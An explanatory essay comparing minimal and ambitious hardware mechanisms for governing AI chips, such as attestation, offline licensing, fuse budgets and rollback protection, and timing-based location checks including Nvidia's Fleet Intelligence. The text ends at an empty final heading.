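# Minimal attestation features or ambitious on-chip governance: where to start with AI chips

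## What an AI chip can report and what it can be made to refuse

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip, or in the equipment around it, that let someone other than the chip's owner check how the owner uses it or enforce limits on that use. The chips are data-centre accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, and a leading developer may train a single model on more than a hundred thousand of them. Governments and researchers want these mechanisms mainly to enforce export controls, and hope eventually to use them to verify international agreements on AI, if states sign any. Proposals range from a signature that identifies one chip to circuitry that halts a forbidden training run. Chipmakers could ship some of these features within about a year, but the rest exist only as designs.

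### Why the chip, when there are already inspectors

Unlike software and data, advanced chips can't be copied cheaply, and very few companies can make them. According to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, TSMC fabricates the chips, Nvidia leads in designing them, and ASML and a few others build the manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them can leave nearly all other electronics alone. Supply may not stay this concentrated, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started their own chip projects.

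The United States has so far controlled AI chips through export licences and blacklists. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, finds these controls hard to enforce and hard to target. Exporters check buyers against a blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. Because officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export, the rules also restrict harmless buyers.

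More checking after the sale would help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten methods, distinguishing between checks on where a chip is, who has it and what it is used for. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low on effectiveness because people can forge documents. They rate on-site inspections high, but these are labour-intensive, and the Commerce Department bureau in charge has a small budget. Inspectors can also be fooled. American prosecutors allege that men tied to the server builder Super Micro staged dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then requiring cryptographic proof, which a sticker cannot provide, from a powered-on chip.

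Only one of the ten methods, a location check that times signals, depends on replies from the chip itself, and it cannot work while the chip is unpowered in a crate. To establish who is using a chip and for what purpose, Avellar and Grunewald rely on company records and audits.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

A signed device identity uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make them.

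When Nvidia manufactures an H100, it burns a unique device identity key into fuses in the silicon. Nvidia has published few details of what happens next, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. Only one security processor on the chip can access the identity key, and it signs reports with another key that descends from the identity key. Nvidia backs these keys with a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that the key below it is genuine, with Nvidia's own root key at the top.

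To test a chip, a verifier sends it a new random number, and the chip signs a reply containing that number. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, then follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. Without a new number for each test, an owner could record one valid reply, sell the chip, and replay the recording for years.

All of this assumes that the owner cannot read the private key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read it could copy it to a second device, which would answer challenges from an approved country while the original chip worked somewhere else. The verifier must also trust Nvidia, since whoever controls the root key could vouch for a chip that does not exist. An American export official may be comfortable with that, but an inspector sent by a rival government under a treaty probably would not be.

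### What attestation adds, and where it runs out

Identity alone establishes which chip is replying. Attestation adds information about the chip's condition to the signed reply. As the chip starts up, it computes short digital fingerprints, called measurements, of the firmware and settings it has loaded, and includes them in the signed reply. A verifier who knows the fingerprint of the approved firmware can then tell whether the owner has replaced it.

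Cloud companies already use attestation together with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that keeps a customer's data secret even from the operator of the machine. On the H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested, this protection covered one GPU at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer setup that also encrypts the links between several GPUs in one system, so the technology is no longer limited to a single chip. But a large training run still spans many such systems, and somebody would have to combine their separate reports into one that covers the whole run.

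The purpose of a computation is harder to report. A chip can count its multiplications and sign the total, but the total could be the same for a climate model and a language model. *Resourced Authority* (2026) gives the general rule that attestation can cover only quantities that hardware can meter, and that judgements about meaning or harm have to be made elsewhere. Statistical classifiers can narrow the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites work in which classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types, using signs such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the workload. In principle, a trusted execution environment could go further and prove that a particular program ran on particular data. But someone must first have examined the program, and Ansari repeats an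 earlier assessment that such detailed checks are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data.

Attestation alone does not establish where a machine is either, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. Locating the machine requires an additional measurement.

Nvidia designed its protections for a customer who distrusts the company hosting the machine, but export officials have to distrust the chip's owner, who may have it on a laboratory bench for months. Gu and colleagues list sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, as outside Nvidia's threat model. They also describe the system as proprietary and difficult to inspect, so a government relying on it would have to take a good deal on trust.

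### Reporting, stopping, and where the feature lives

The other features under discussion build on identity and attestation.

Usage logging records how much a chip has computed without interfering with the computing. Current AI chips already contain counters for operations, memory transfers and traffic between chips, which engineers use to find faults and tune performance. Users can reset these counters, so O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters that users cannot reset, along with counters that only go up and keep their value when the power goes off. Keeping the value is complicated because flash memory holds data without power but wears out if it is constantly rewritten. One suggestion is to save the count every hour or so and use a small capacitor to power a last save when the power fails.

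Location verification measures how long a chip takes to send signed replies to servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Nvidia is developing a tool based on this principle.

Offline licensing makes a chip slow down or stop once it has used up the computation that a signed licence allows, without needing a network connection. A workload limit goes further and blocks particular kinds of computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe one version that connects a fixed set of chips at high speed but throttles their links to everything else, and another that caps how many chips may connect and lets a regulator adjust the cap. Both are meant to keep an owner from assembling a cluster big enough for frontier training, but they become less effective as developers get better at training across slow connections.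 The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, would put a separate guarantee processor in the path of all the chip's traffic to check or enforce rules.

These features differ in whether they only report or can also stop the chip. They also differ in whether they are implemented in firmware, the low-level software that a maker can update after sale, or in silicon, which nobody can change once the chip is made.

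| Feature | Reports or stops | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Signed device identity | Reports | Key in silicon, already in Nvidia's data-centre chips |
| Attestation | Reports | Silicon key, with firmware taking part in the measurements |
| Usage logging | Reports | Firmware reading existing counters; new silicon if the owner must not be able to reset them |
| Location verification | Reports | Firmware, plus servers outside the chip |
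| Offline licensing | Stops | Firmware in early versions, hardened security hardware later |
| Workload limit | Stops | Software for cooperative owners, new hardware for the rest |

Changing firmware is quicker than changing hardware. O'Gara and colleagues stress that some mechanisms need no redesign of the chip, which matters because factories are shipping unmodified chips in growing numbers. But an update cannot fix every chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that many chips already in use lack the firmware that a location check or a licence would need, a gap that will last as long as those chips stay in use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the hardware, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

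Whether a rule is in firmware or silicon also affects how a mistake can be fixed. A maker can patch faulty firmware, provided that owners install the patch and cannot go back to the old version, but a fault in the silicon remains until somebody replaces the chip. However, anyone who can rewrite the firmware can also rewrite the rule, which is a concern for buyers who distrust the maker's government.

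Offline licensing is usually grouped with the minimal features because an early version could arrive as a firmware update. CNAS proposed exactly that as a short-term measure, ahead of any new protection against tampering. But its effect puts it among the strongest features, since a chip without a valid licence may be close to useless. CNAS insists in its working paper that offline licensing does not imply the power to shut a chip down at will. This is partly right, because the owner knows how much computation the current licence allows, but the issuer can still decline to sign the next one. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it gives one party a power that many states will refuse to accept.

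### How much tampering a mechanism has to survive

A tamper-proof design would defeat every relevant attacker, or disable the chip before the attack succeeded. A tamper-evident design lets the attack happen but leaves a lasting trace for an inspector to find. CNAS proposes starting with firmware, then moving to tamper-evident hardware, and only then towards tamper-proofing. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard in any case, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect cheating rather than make it impossible.

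Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues use a CNAS classification that distinguishes three kinds of owner: those who will spend little and fear being caught, those who will spend a lot but still want to hide it, and those who will spend a lot and do not care who finds out. Tamper evidence should deter owners who fear being caught, as long as someone inspects the chips. It does very little against a government that has decided to break the rules openly. Attack tools are also getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that can image a chip's inner structure.

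### Belief and acceptance

A mechanism's credibility depends on whether the people who rely on its reports believe them, and whether the people who must live with it accept that it is what its makers claim or see it as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to spy on the machine or take control of it.

CNAS illustrates the second part with two examples. The Clipper chip of the 1990s gave American agencies a built-in route to private communications, and it was never widely adopted. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, blocks unauthorised software, and people buy the phones anyway. So a feature with the power to refuse can still be accepted, and acceptance seems to depend on whom the feature serves. Apple's module helps protect the buyer from thieves, whereas an export licence enforced on the chip restrains the buyer on behalf of someone else. O'Gara and colleagues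 suggest ways to ease suspicion, such as publishing the mechanism's design, sharing data only with the owner's knowledge, and having chips accept only updates that several governments have approved. They also observe that a rule enforced locally may reveal less than a report sent to a regulator, so a reporting feature is not necessarily less intrusive.

Trust in a chip's reports and buyers' willingness to accept the chip can fail separately. An owner who extracts a signing key can forge reports, but this doesn't reveal that the maker has access to the chip. If a government withholds licence renewals during a trade dispute, buyers will have good reason to refuse the next version, even though every report may still be accurate.

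Early versions of these mechanisms will probably have flaws, because little of the existing technology was designed to withstand a hostile owner. One camp would start with a narrow feature that runs on mostly existing hardware, offers few guarantees and may be broken soon. The other would wait for a full on-chip scheme, in which dedicated, hardened hardware enforces rules on workloads. That scheme might last longer, but every party would have to trust it with much more. When someone does find a flaw, which starting point would leave people more willing to believe the reports and accept a successor?

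## Offline licensing delivered by firmware update

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS expected the first on-chip controls to be weak and designed its plan accordingly. In the first of three stages, chipmakers would update the firmware of exported AI chips so that each chip needs a digital operating licence tied to the terms of its export licence. CNAS would use this as an extra precaution on already planned exports to places where buyers are likely to pass chips on. Because these sales would go ahead anyway, the exporting government would be in about the same position as now if someone bypassed the licensing, with a chip in a risky place and paperwork on who should have it.

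The second stage would make the chips tamper-evident, which CNAS thinks could be secure enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would get stronger protection, working towards tamper-proofing, so that governments would depend less on inspections. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog overview from early 2026, roughly matches the stages to CNAS's three kinds of owner: firmware for the least determined, tamper evidence for those who would cheat secretly, and tamper-proofing for those who would cheat openly.

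CNAS wants the Commerce Department to base export licences on the destination and the device's security features, as a way of deciding when a mechanism is ready for countries where it is more likely to be attacked. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, would pay outsiders to look for flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security of chips already on sale. Some such test seems necessary, because if a lock is first used in a country where nobody has much reason to break it and survives for two years, officials learn almost nothing about how it would fare in China.

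CNAS suggests promising chipmakers access to export markets if they build in specified security features, for example by easing the presumption that the government will refuse sales to lower-risk Chinese customers. That may well be the only incentive strong enough to interest chipmakers. But once officials approve a sale because a chip has these features, they are relying on them rather than treating them as an extra precaution, so defeating them does real damage. The plan is cautious only as long as officials withhold such approvals until the features have proved secure enough to justify them.

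### What a licence contains and what the chip does with it

CNAS and the research organisation RAND both described offline licensing in early 2024 but did not work out a specific design. Petrie (2024) set out to supply the simplest possible design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. His licence is a small file that records only the number of clock cycles it allows (ticks of the signal that paces the chip's circuits), the identity of the chip it is for, and the licence's serial number. The regulator signs the file with its private key.

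When the chip starts up, it first checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, a standard protection called secure boot. The firmware then looks for a licence in the chip's local memory and puts it through four checks:

1. The chip identity in the licence must match the chip's own.
2. The licence's serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. The allowance must be reasonable, so not negative, for instance.
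4. The signature must match the regulator's public key. The manufacturer places this key inside the firmware, so an owner who swapped it for another would invalidate the manufacturer's signature.

If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does not compute. If one does, the chip records the licence's serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can then run anything, and the meter falls with every clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Petrie would let owners load several licences in advance so that long jobs are not interrupted.

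Ansari notes that RAND's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting it. This is gentler on an owner whose license renewal fails to arrive, and it still leaves a smuggler with very little computing power, since 100,000 chips at 1% do the work of 1,000 at full performance.

The owner of chips in a data centre with no internet connection could collect the chips' identities, send them to the regulator through a web portal or by email, and carry the signed licence files back to the data centre. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licences from their existing servers but not decide who gets them, because refusing a customer is bad publicity for a chipmaker.

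### Why it counts clock cycles

O'Gara and colleagues list many other quantities a licence could meter, including arithmetic operations, energy, and the volume of data moving to memory or between chips. Several of these would reveal more about the workload, since heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests distributed training. Petrie chose clock cycles because they track the time a chip spends in use, which is easy to write rules about, and because every AI chip can count them. Most chips probably also have several internal clocks, so the firmware could compare their readings and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

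The choice also reflects Petrie's modest goal for the first version, which only has to switch a chip on or off for a given owner. It doesn't have to distinguish between workloads, so a week of weather forecasting uses up about the same allowance as a week of training a language model. For this reason, Petrie thinks the firmware changes would probably be simpler than those for Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining. He roughly estimated, without access to the chips' internal details, that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

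Because the licence is so simple, regulators cannot use it to stop one dangerous project at a company that also runs hospital software without cutting off whole chips. Petrie says a later firmware update could add finer controls, but those controls would have to recognise workloads, which is the difficulty his first version avoids.

### How long the fuses last

The second check depends on the chip keeping a record of the licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory can hold this record, but an owner may be able to alter it and reuse a licence. Petrie prefers fuses, tiny elements that the chip can burn once and never restore. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses.

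Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running constantly at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use that up in 6.8 days and need about 54 licences a year. If the chip has 100 spare fuse bits and burns one for each licence, the bits will run out after 681 days. Most owners will want to keep an expensive chip for longer than that.

The regulator can make the fuses last longer by putting more cycles in each licence. But a chip can then keep running for up to the full length of a licence after the regulator decides to stop it, even if the owner has no other licences in store. With *N* spare bits and a service life of *T*, each licence has to last at least *T*/*N*. For a service life of five years, that is 18 days with 100 spare bits and two months with 30.

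| Cycles per licence | Duration at 1.7 GHz | Licences a year | Life of 100 fuse bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 day | about 360 | about 3 months |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.8 days | 54 | 1.9 years |
| 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 18 days | 20 | 5 years |
| 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 6 months | 2 | 50 years |

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, the American congressman Foster (2025) described six-month licences as an option. Licences of that length would not exhaust the fuses, but a regulator facing an emergency might have to wait half a year for a licence to expire.

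Restarts make the problem worse. In Petrie's design, the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so each start uses up a new licence and burns another fuse. A chip restarted every week will burn 100 fuses in 100 weeks, however large an allowance each licence grants. Saving the remaining allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot, which many chips lack.

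Petrie proposes a way to avoid the fuses. At each start, the chip would generate a request containing fresh random data, the owner would pass it to the regulator, and the regulator would sign it. An old licence would be useless because it answers an old request, so the chip would not need to store anything between starts. However, the owner could no longer collect licences in advance, and the regulator, probably using a server, would have to sign a new request every time a chip restarts.

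Stored licences weaken revocation in another way. An owner who expects to be refused licences could save them up and keep computing long after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that before granting a chip more licences, the regulator ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

### What keeps the old firmware out

To keep the licence requirement in place, a chip needs rollback protection as well as signature checks. The manufacturer also signed the firmware it released before licences existed, so a chip that checked only signatures would still run that firmware. With rollback protection, the chip stores the number of the oldest firmware version it may run. This number can only increase, and at each start the chip refuses any older version.

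The factory can raise that number for new chips. For chips already sold, the owner has to raise it when installing the licensing firmware. Petrie wants the chip to attest to the new minimum afterwards, which may require adding a field to its existing reports. He suggests compelling owners to update by law where possible, or else making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These are sensible ways to persuade a company that buys chips openly, but a smuggler who already has the chips has no reason to install the update and can run the old firmware for as long as the chips last.

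The same protection matters when a flawed version of the firmware has to be replaced. Suppose version 5 contains a flaw and version 6 repairs it. Any chip whose stored minimum is 5 or lower will still accept version 5 until its owner installs version 6 and raises the minimum. The regulator could refuse to license chips that have not attested to the change, but an owner who had already used the flaw to get round the licence check would not need a licence. CNAS's more ambitious design includes a hardened security module that would stop a chip from running outdated firmware, so owners would have to install patches. The early version of licensing, delivered by firmware update, would lack that module.

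Petrie ranks firmware verification, rollback protection and memory that an attacker would find difficult to modify as highly important. He gives medium importance to attestation of the firmware minimum and of licence use, to duplicate meters, and to tamper evidence or tamper-proofing. He infers from a short passage in Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has all three highly important features, since rollback protection cannot work without some secure memory. The inference is reasonable, but the brief does not give the amount of space left for recording licences. Foster found Nvidia's public documents unclear on whether a debugging mode lets someone bypass secure boot, and said that exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode.

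### Attacks on one chip and flaws in all of them

Petrie concedes that without new hardware the scheme is open to physical attack. A chip's owner might tamper with the meter, the comparison between the meter and the allowance, or the halt. He thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, he worries most about attacks that are easy to copy.

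This is a good reason to tolerate some physical weakness, but it doesn't apply to errors in the firmware, which every chip shares. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who reviewed the CNAS and RAND proposals, granted that firmware is much cheaper and more flexible than dedicated hardware, but pointed out that one serious programming error could let an attacker defeat every chip for little more than the cost of defeating the first. He assumed that any such error would be found, because a government trying to get round export controls would invest far more than the people who try to unlock iPhones. Patching would also be harder than usual, because the people holding the chips would want them left unpatched.

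Rohlf concluded that a mechanism must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. That seems too strong for the first stage of the CNAS plan. CNAS claims no long-term value for that stage, which would apply to buyers the government has already approved. Most of these buyers have a business to protect and will want more chips later. Rohlf's objection does hold for a buyer who intends from the start to divert the chips, and Petrie's answer is mostly procedural: testing each release thoroughly, having outsiders attack it, and paying rewards for the flaws they report. Rohlf also noted that every sufficiently powerful chip would need the mechanism, because an adversary will look for chips without it.

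Later writers mostly accept the same division. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* presents Petrie's scheme as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt AI development that needs a lot of computation. It adds that firmware versions would be quick to introduce but may not withstand well-resourced owners. A pause agreed between rival states is about the hardest use anyone has proposed for offline licensing, and the owners most likely to defy it are those the firmware is least able to restrain. Ansari also doubts the meters, and considers a chip's existing performance counters the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a hostile owner.

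### Why there is still no working version

More than two years after Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, nobody appears to have published one for an AI chip. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, described research on licensing AI hardware as "nascent". In April 2026, Ansari judged that licences enforced on the chip need further research if they must resist a hostile state, but are a near-term engineering task if they build on chips' existing security features. The second judgement is compatible with Petrie's estimate, though Ansari based it on published work and not on an attempt to build anything.

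The closest thing to a demonstration predates Petrie's paper. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demo around the security module of an Intel processor, according to a press article on the CNAS website (2024). The demo did not use an AI accelerator, and it did not face a determined owner trying to defeat it. Intel has also sold licences that unlock functions of a chip, under the name Intel On Demand, which shows that a company can run such a system commercially. But Intel's customers pay to gain functions, whereas Petrie's licence would take away a chip's ordinary function unless a regulator agrees, so the reasons to attack it would be much stronger.

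Part of the explanation may be that outsiders cannot easily try the idea. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so a university that wrote the licensing code for an H100 would still need Nvidia to sign it. Nvidia would need a reason to want the feature. The main one Petrie gives is the chance to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out, but no government is obliged to allow those sales.

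*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that work on hardware security for AI governance in general seems to have stalled, because it costs a lot and may bring in little revenue. It names two start-ups working on physical protection: Tamper Sec, which is developing parts that owners could add to existing servers, and Earendil, which is working on hardware that would destroy itself when someone tampers with it. Some private work is therefore under way on the later stages of the CNAS plan, but the supposedly quick first stage still has no public prototype.

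### Would the licensing system outlast its first lock?

Petrie argues that little of the effort would be wasted if the firmware proved too weak, because a hardware version would need the same legal framework and nearly the same approval process. He suggests giving both versions' licences the same structure. The regulator could learn to vet applicants and guard its key during the two to four years engineers spent on the hardware.

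Petrie's own next design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), supports only part of this. He accepts that the firmware version has single points of failure, and proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each new chip. Each block controls an essential operation and stops it when the block's authorisation runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100.

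In the main version of this design, each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence issued for that number, so the numbered file of 2024, which a regulator could write weeks ahead, would not work. The regulator would also have to sign far more licences. Petrie calculates that a million chips, with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, would need two billion signatures a day, compared with about 150,000 a day for the same chips on 6.8-day licences. Ordinary servers could handle the larger number, but owners would depend much more on those servers, and Petrie recommends that each licence last for some days in case the connection fails.

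The two papers' designs partly overlap. The 2024 paper's alternative for chips without secure memory already had the chip send a random request and wait for a signed answer, so a regulator that started with that version would have less to change later. The 2025 paper also includes a backup design that returns to counting licences, in case the random number generators prove unreliable. It gives each block 2,000 one-way bits, enough for daily licences over five years, whereas the firmware version can use only the bits the chip has left over.

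The designs differ more in how they store the regulator's public key. The firmware version keeps it in the firmware, where an update can replace it, while the 2025 design fixes it in the circuit during manufacture to prevent tampering. If someone stole the matching private key, the regulator could not replace the key on existing hardwired chips. Petrie suggests limiting the damage by requiring several parties to sign and by using different keys for different batches. A hardwired key would also make it harder to hand over control. If the United States started the system alone and later wanted an international body to run it, a firmware update could install the new body's key. With hardwired chips, the body would have to take over the American key and trust that nobody in the US government had kept a copy.

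The approval process carries over better than the file format. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)*, which Petrie co-wrote, keeps time-limited licences as one option, but such a licence might permit a particular act, like a very large training run by a developer who has passed an audit. An office that had only checked who owns which chip would need new staff to judge that. *Resourced Authority*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, also relies on signed licences with a budget and an expiry date that the device checks. It treats whoever holds the signing key as the real authority, whatever hardware does the checking.

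So Petrie is probably right about one kind of failure. If researchers find an error in the meter, the regulator can truthfully say that its decisions were sound and only the hardware was at fault, and owners who accepted the first version have no obvious reason to reject a better one. But if the regulator had carelessly lost its key or misused its power to refuse renewals, owners would distrust the regulator itself. Moving the same regulator and approval process to stronger hardware would then only make its decisions harder to avoid.

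## Location checks and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Location checks are already running in data centres, while offline licensing, another of the minimal features, still lacks a public prototype. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports which GPUs a data centre holds and where they are. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional aid for operators, and on 30 November 2026 announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run it. The software can't switch a chip off, so a smuggler it exposes keeps the computing power until Nvidia or a government acts.

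### How a round trip caps the distance

Timing-based location checks measure how long a chip takes to respond to the random-number test that establishes its identity. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the number and times the signed reply.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal travels at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this maximum distance. A cautious verifier would assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because parts of the route may use radio or laser links. That raises the maximum distance for 10 milliseconds to 1,500 km.

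Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 1,800 km from southern China:

| Round trip | Farthest possible in fibre | Farthest possible at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Not if the whole route is fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes, but it could also be in Malaysia on a slow connection |

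Routers, cable detours and signing all add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. But the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure nobody can make the chip sign faster. It can also repeat the test and keep the quickest reply, because a single quick reply rules out a distant location.

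An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look nearer is much harder. Someone with a chip in Shenzhen could set up a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur, but the relay would not have the chip's private key, so it would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and wait at least 25 milliseconds for the answer. Ordinary internet location services are easy to fool with a relay because they don't require a signature.

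With several landmarks, the chip must lie inside all the circles. Near a border this may still not be precise enough. To show that a chip 100 km from China has not crossed the border, a landmark close to the data centre would need a reply within about a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for the chip to sign it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, acknowledges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is much less precise than GPS, but considers it precise enough for enforcing export controls. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

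### What a quick reply leaves open

A quick reply proves that something holding the chip's private key was near the landmark at that moment. It proves the chip itself was there only if the key has never left the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A copy of the key left in Malaysia would then pass every check, even after the chip had been moved.

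A quick reply doesn't identify the user either. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of a cloud company that rents a server to an approved customer and later lets someone else use it. The server never moves, so the location check returns the same result. GPUs in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents over the internet would also pass, and some Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad.

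A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off, behind a faulty network connection or still in its packaging. A regulator could treat a missing reply as suspicious after a deadline, but a short deadline would cast suspicion on honest buyers who hadn't finished building their data centres, and a long one would give smugglers time to move the chips.

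### From a demonstration to an optional tool

IAPS found that chipmakers could probably add timing checks through software alone and maintain them for several years, all for less than $1 million. It suggested that they experiment first on chips at high risk of smuggling. Transformer later reported a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at roughly $25,000 a year each. The two estimates must be based on very different networks, since $1 million would pay for only ten such servers over four years. Using existing cloud servers might cost less. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service, so the basic method works on hardware Nvidia has been selling for years.

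Foster, the American congressman, made a similar point before he introduced a bill on the subject in 2025. He told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He wanted rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be weak enough for export to China. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report of the regulator's statement that "US AI experts" had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. These are close to the two functions Foster wanted. The regulator may have mistaken a claim that the parts were available for a claim that the functions already existed, or it may have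 found the confusion useful. Either way, it could cite Americans who had said tracking would be easy.

Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that building either into a GPU would be a bad idea. Transformer notes that a timing check needs neither. That is true, but the Chinese regulator had complained about location tracking as well as remote shutdown, and Nvidia's denial does not rule out tracking.

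In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately shown customers software for tracking its chips and planned to offer it as an optional update. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The company's statement described a service for data-centre operators to monitor the "health and inventory" of their GPUs and did not mention smuggling. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it would help against smugglers.

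Customers install a program called an agent on their own servers. The agent collects data on the chips' temperature, power draw, memory traffic and use, and sends it to a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia presented the software as an open-source monitoring tool that cannot disable a GPU or change how it behaves. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it.

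### How the optional tool became a requirement

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. The first pressure to use it was commercial. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a company that depends on scarce GPUs would find it hard to refuse. Enrolment was voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

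The announcement of 30 November went further, requiring neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its staff would continue to visit customers after delivery, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due before Congress that week to explain how the company's chips had reached China.

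The requirement comes from Nvidia, not a law, but Congress is considering a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). So it is unclear whether the audits will use signed replies and a clock, although the 2025 descriptions suggest the tool could support this.

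TecnoAndroid also reports that the tool works with three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H20, the auditor seems to depend on reports from ordinary software on the owner's server, and the owner could modify that software. The H100 demonstration used the chip's own signature, so the gap is not due to a hardware limitation, and a later version of the tool might close it.

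Support for older chips matters because smugglers have traded heavily in them. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along smuggling routes in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. They included the H100 and the even older A100, which is not on TecnoAndroid's list of supported generations. The buyers included shell companies and supposed research projects, neither of which is a neocloud. A company set up only to receive one shipment and then disappear will not be running Nvidia's software when an auditor checks.

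### Chips in boxes

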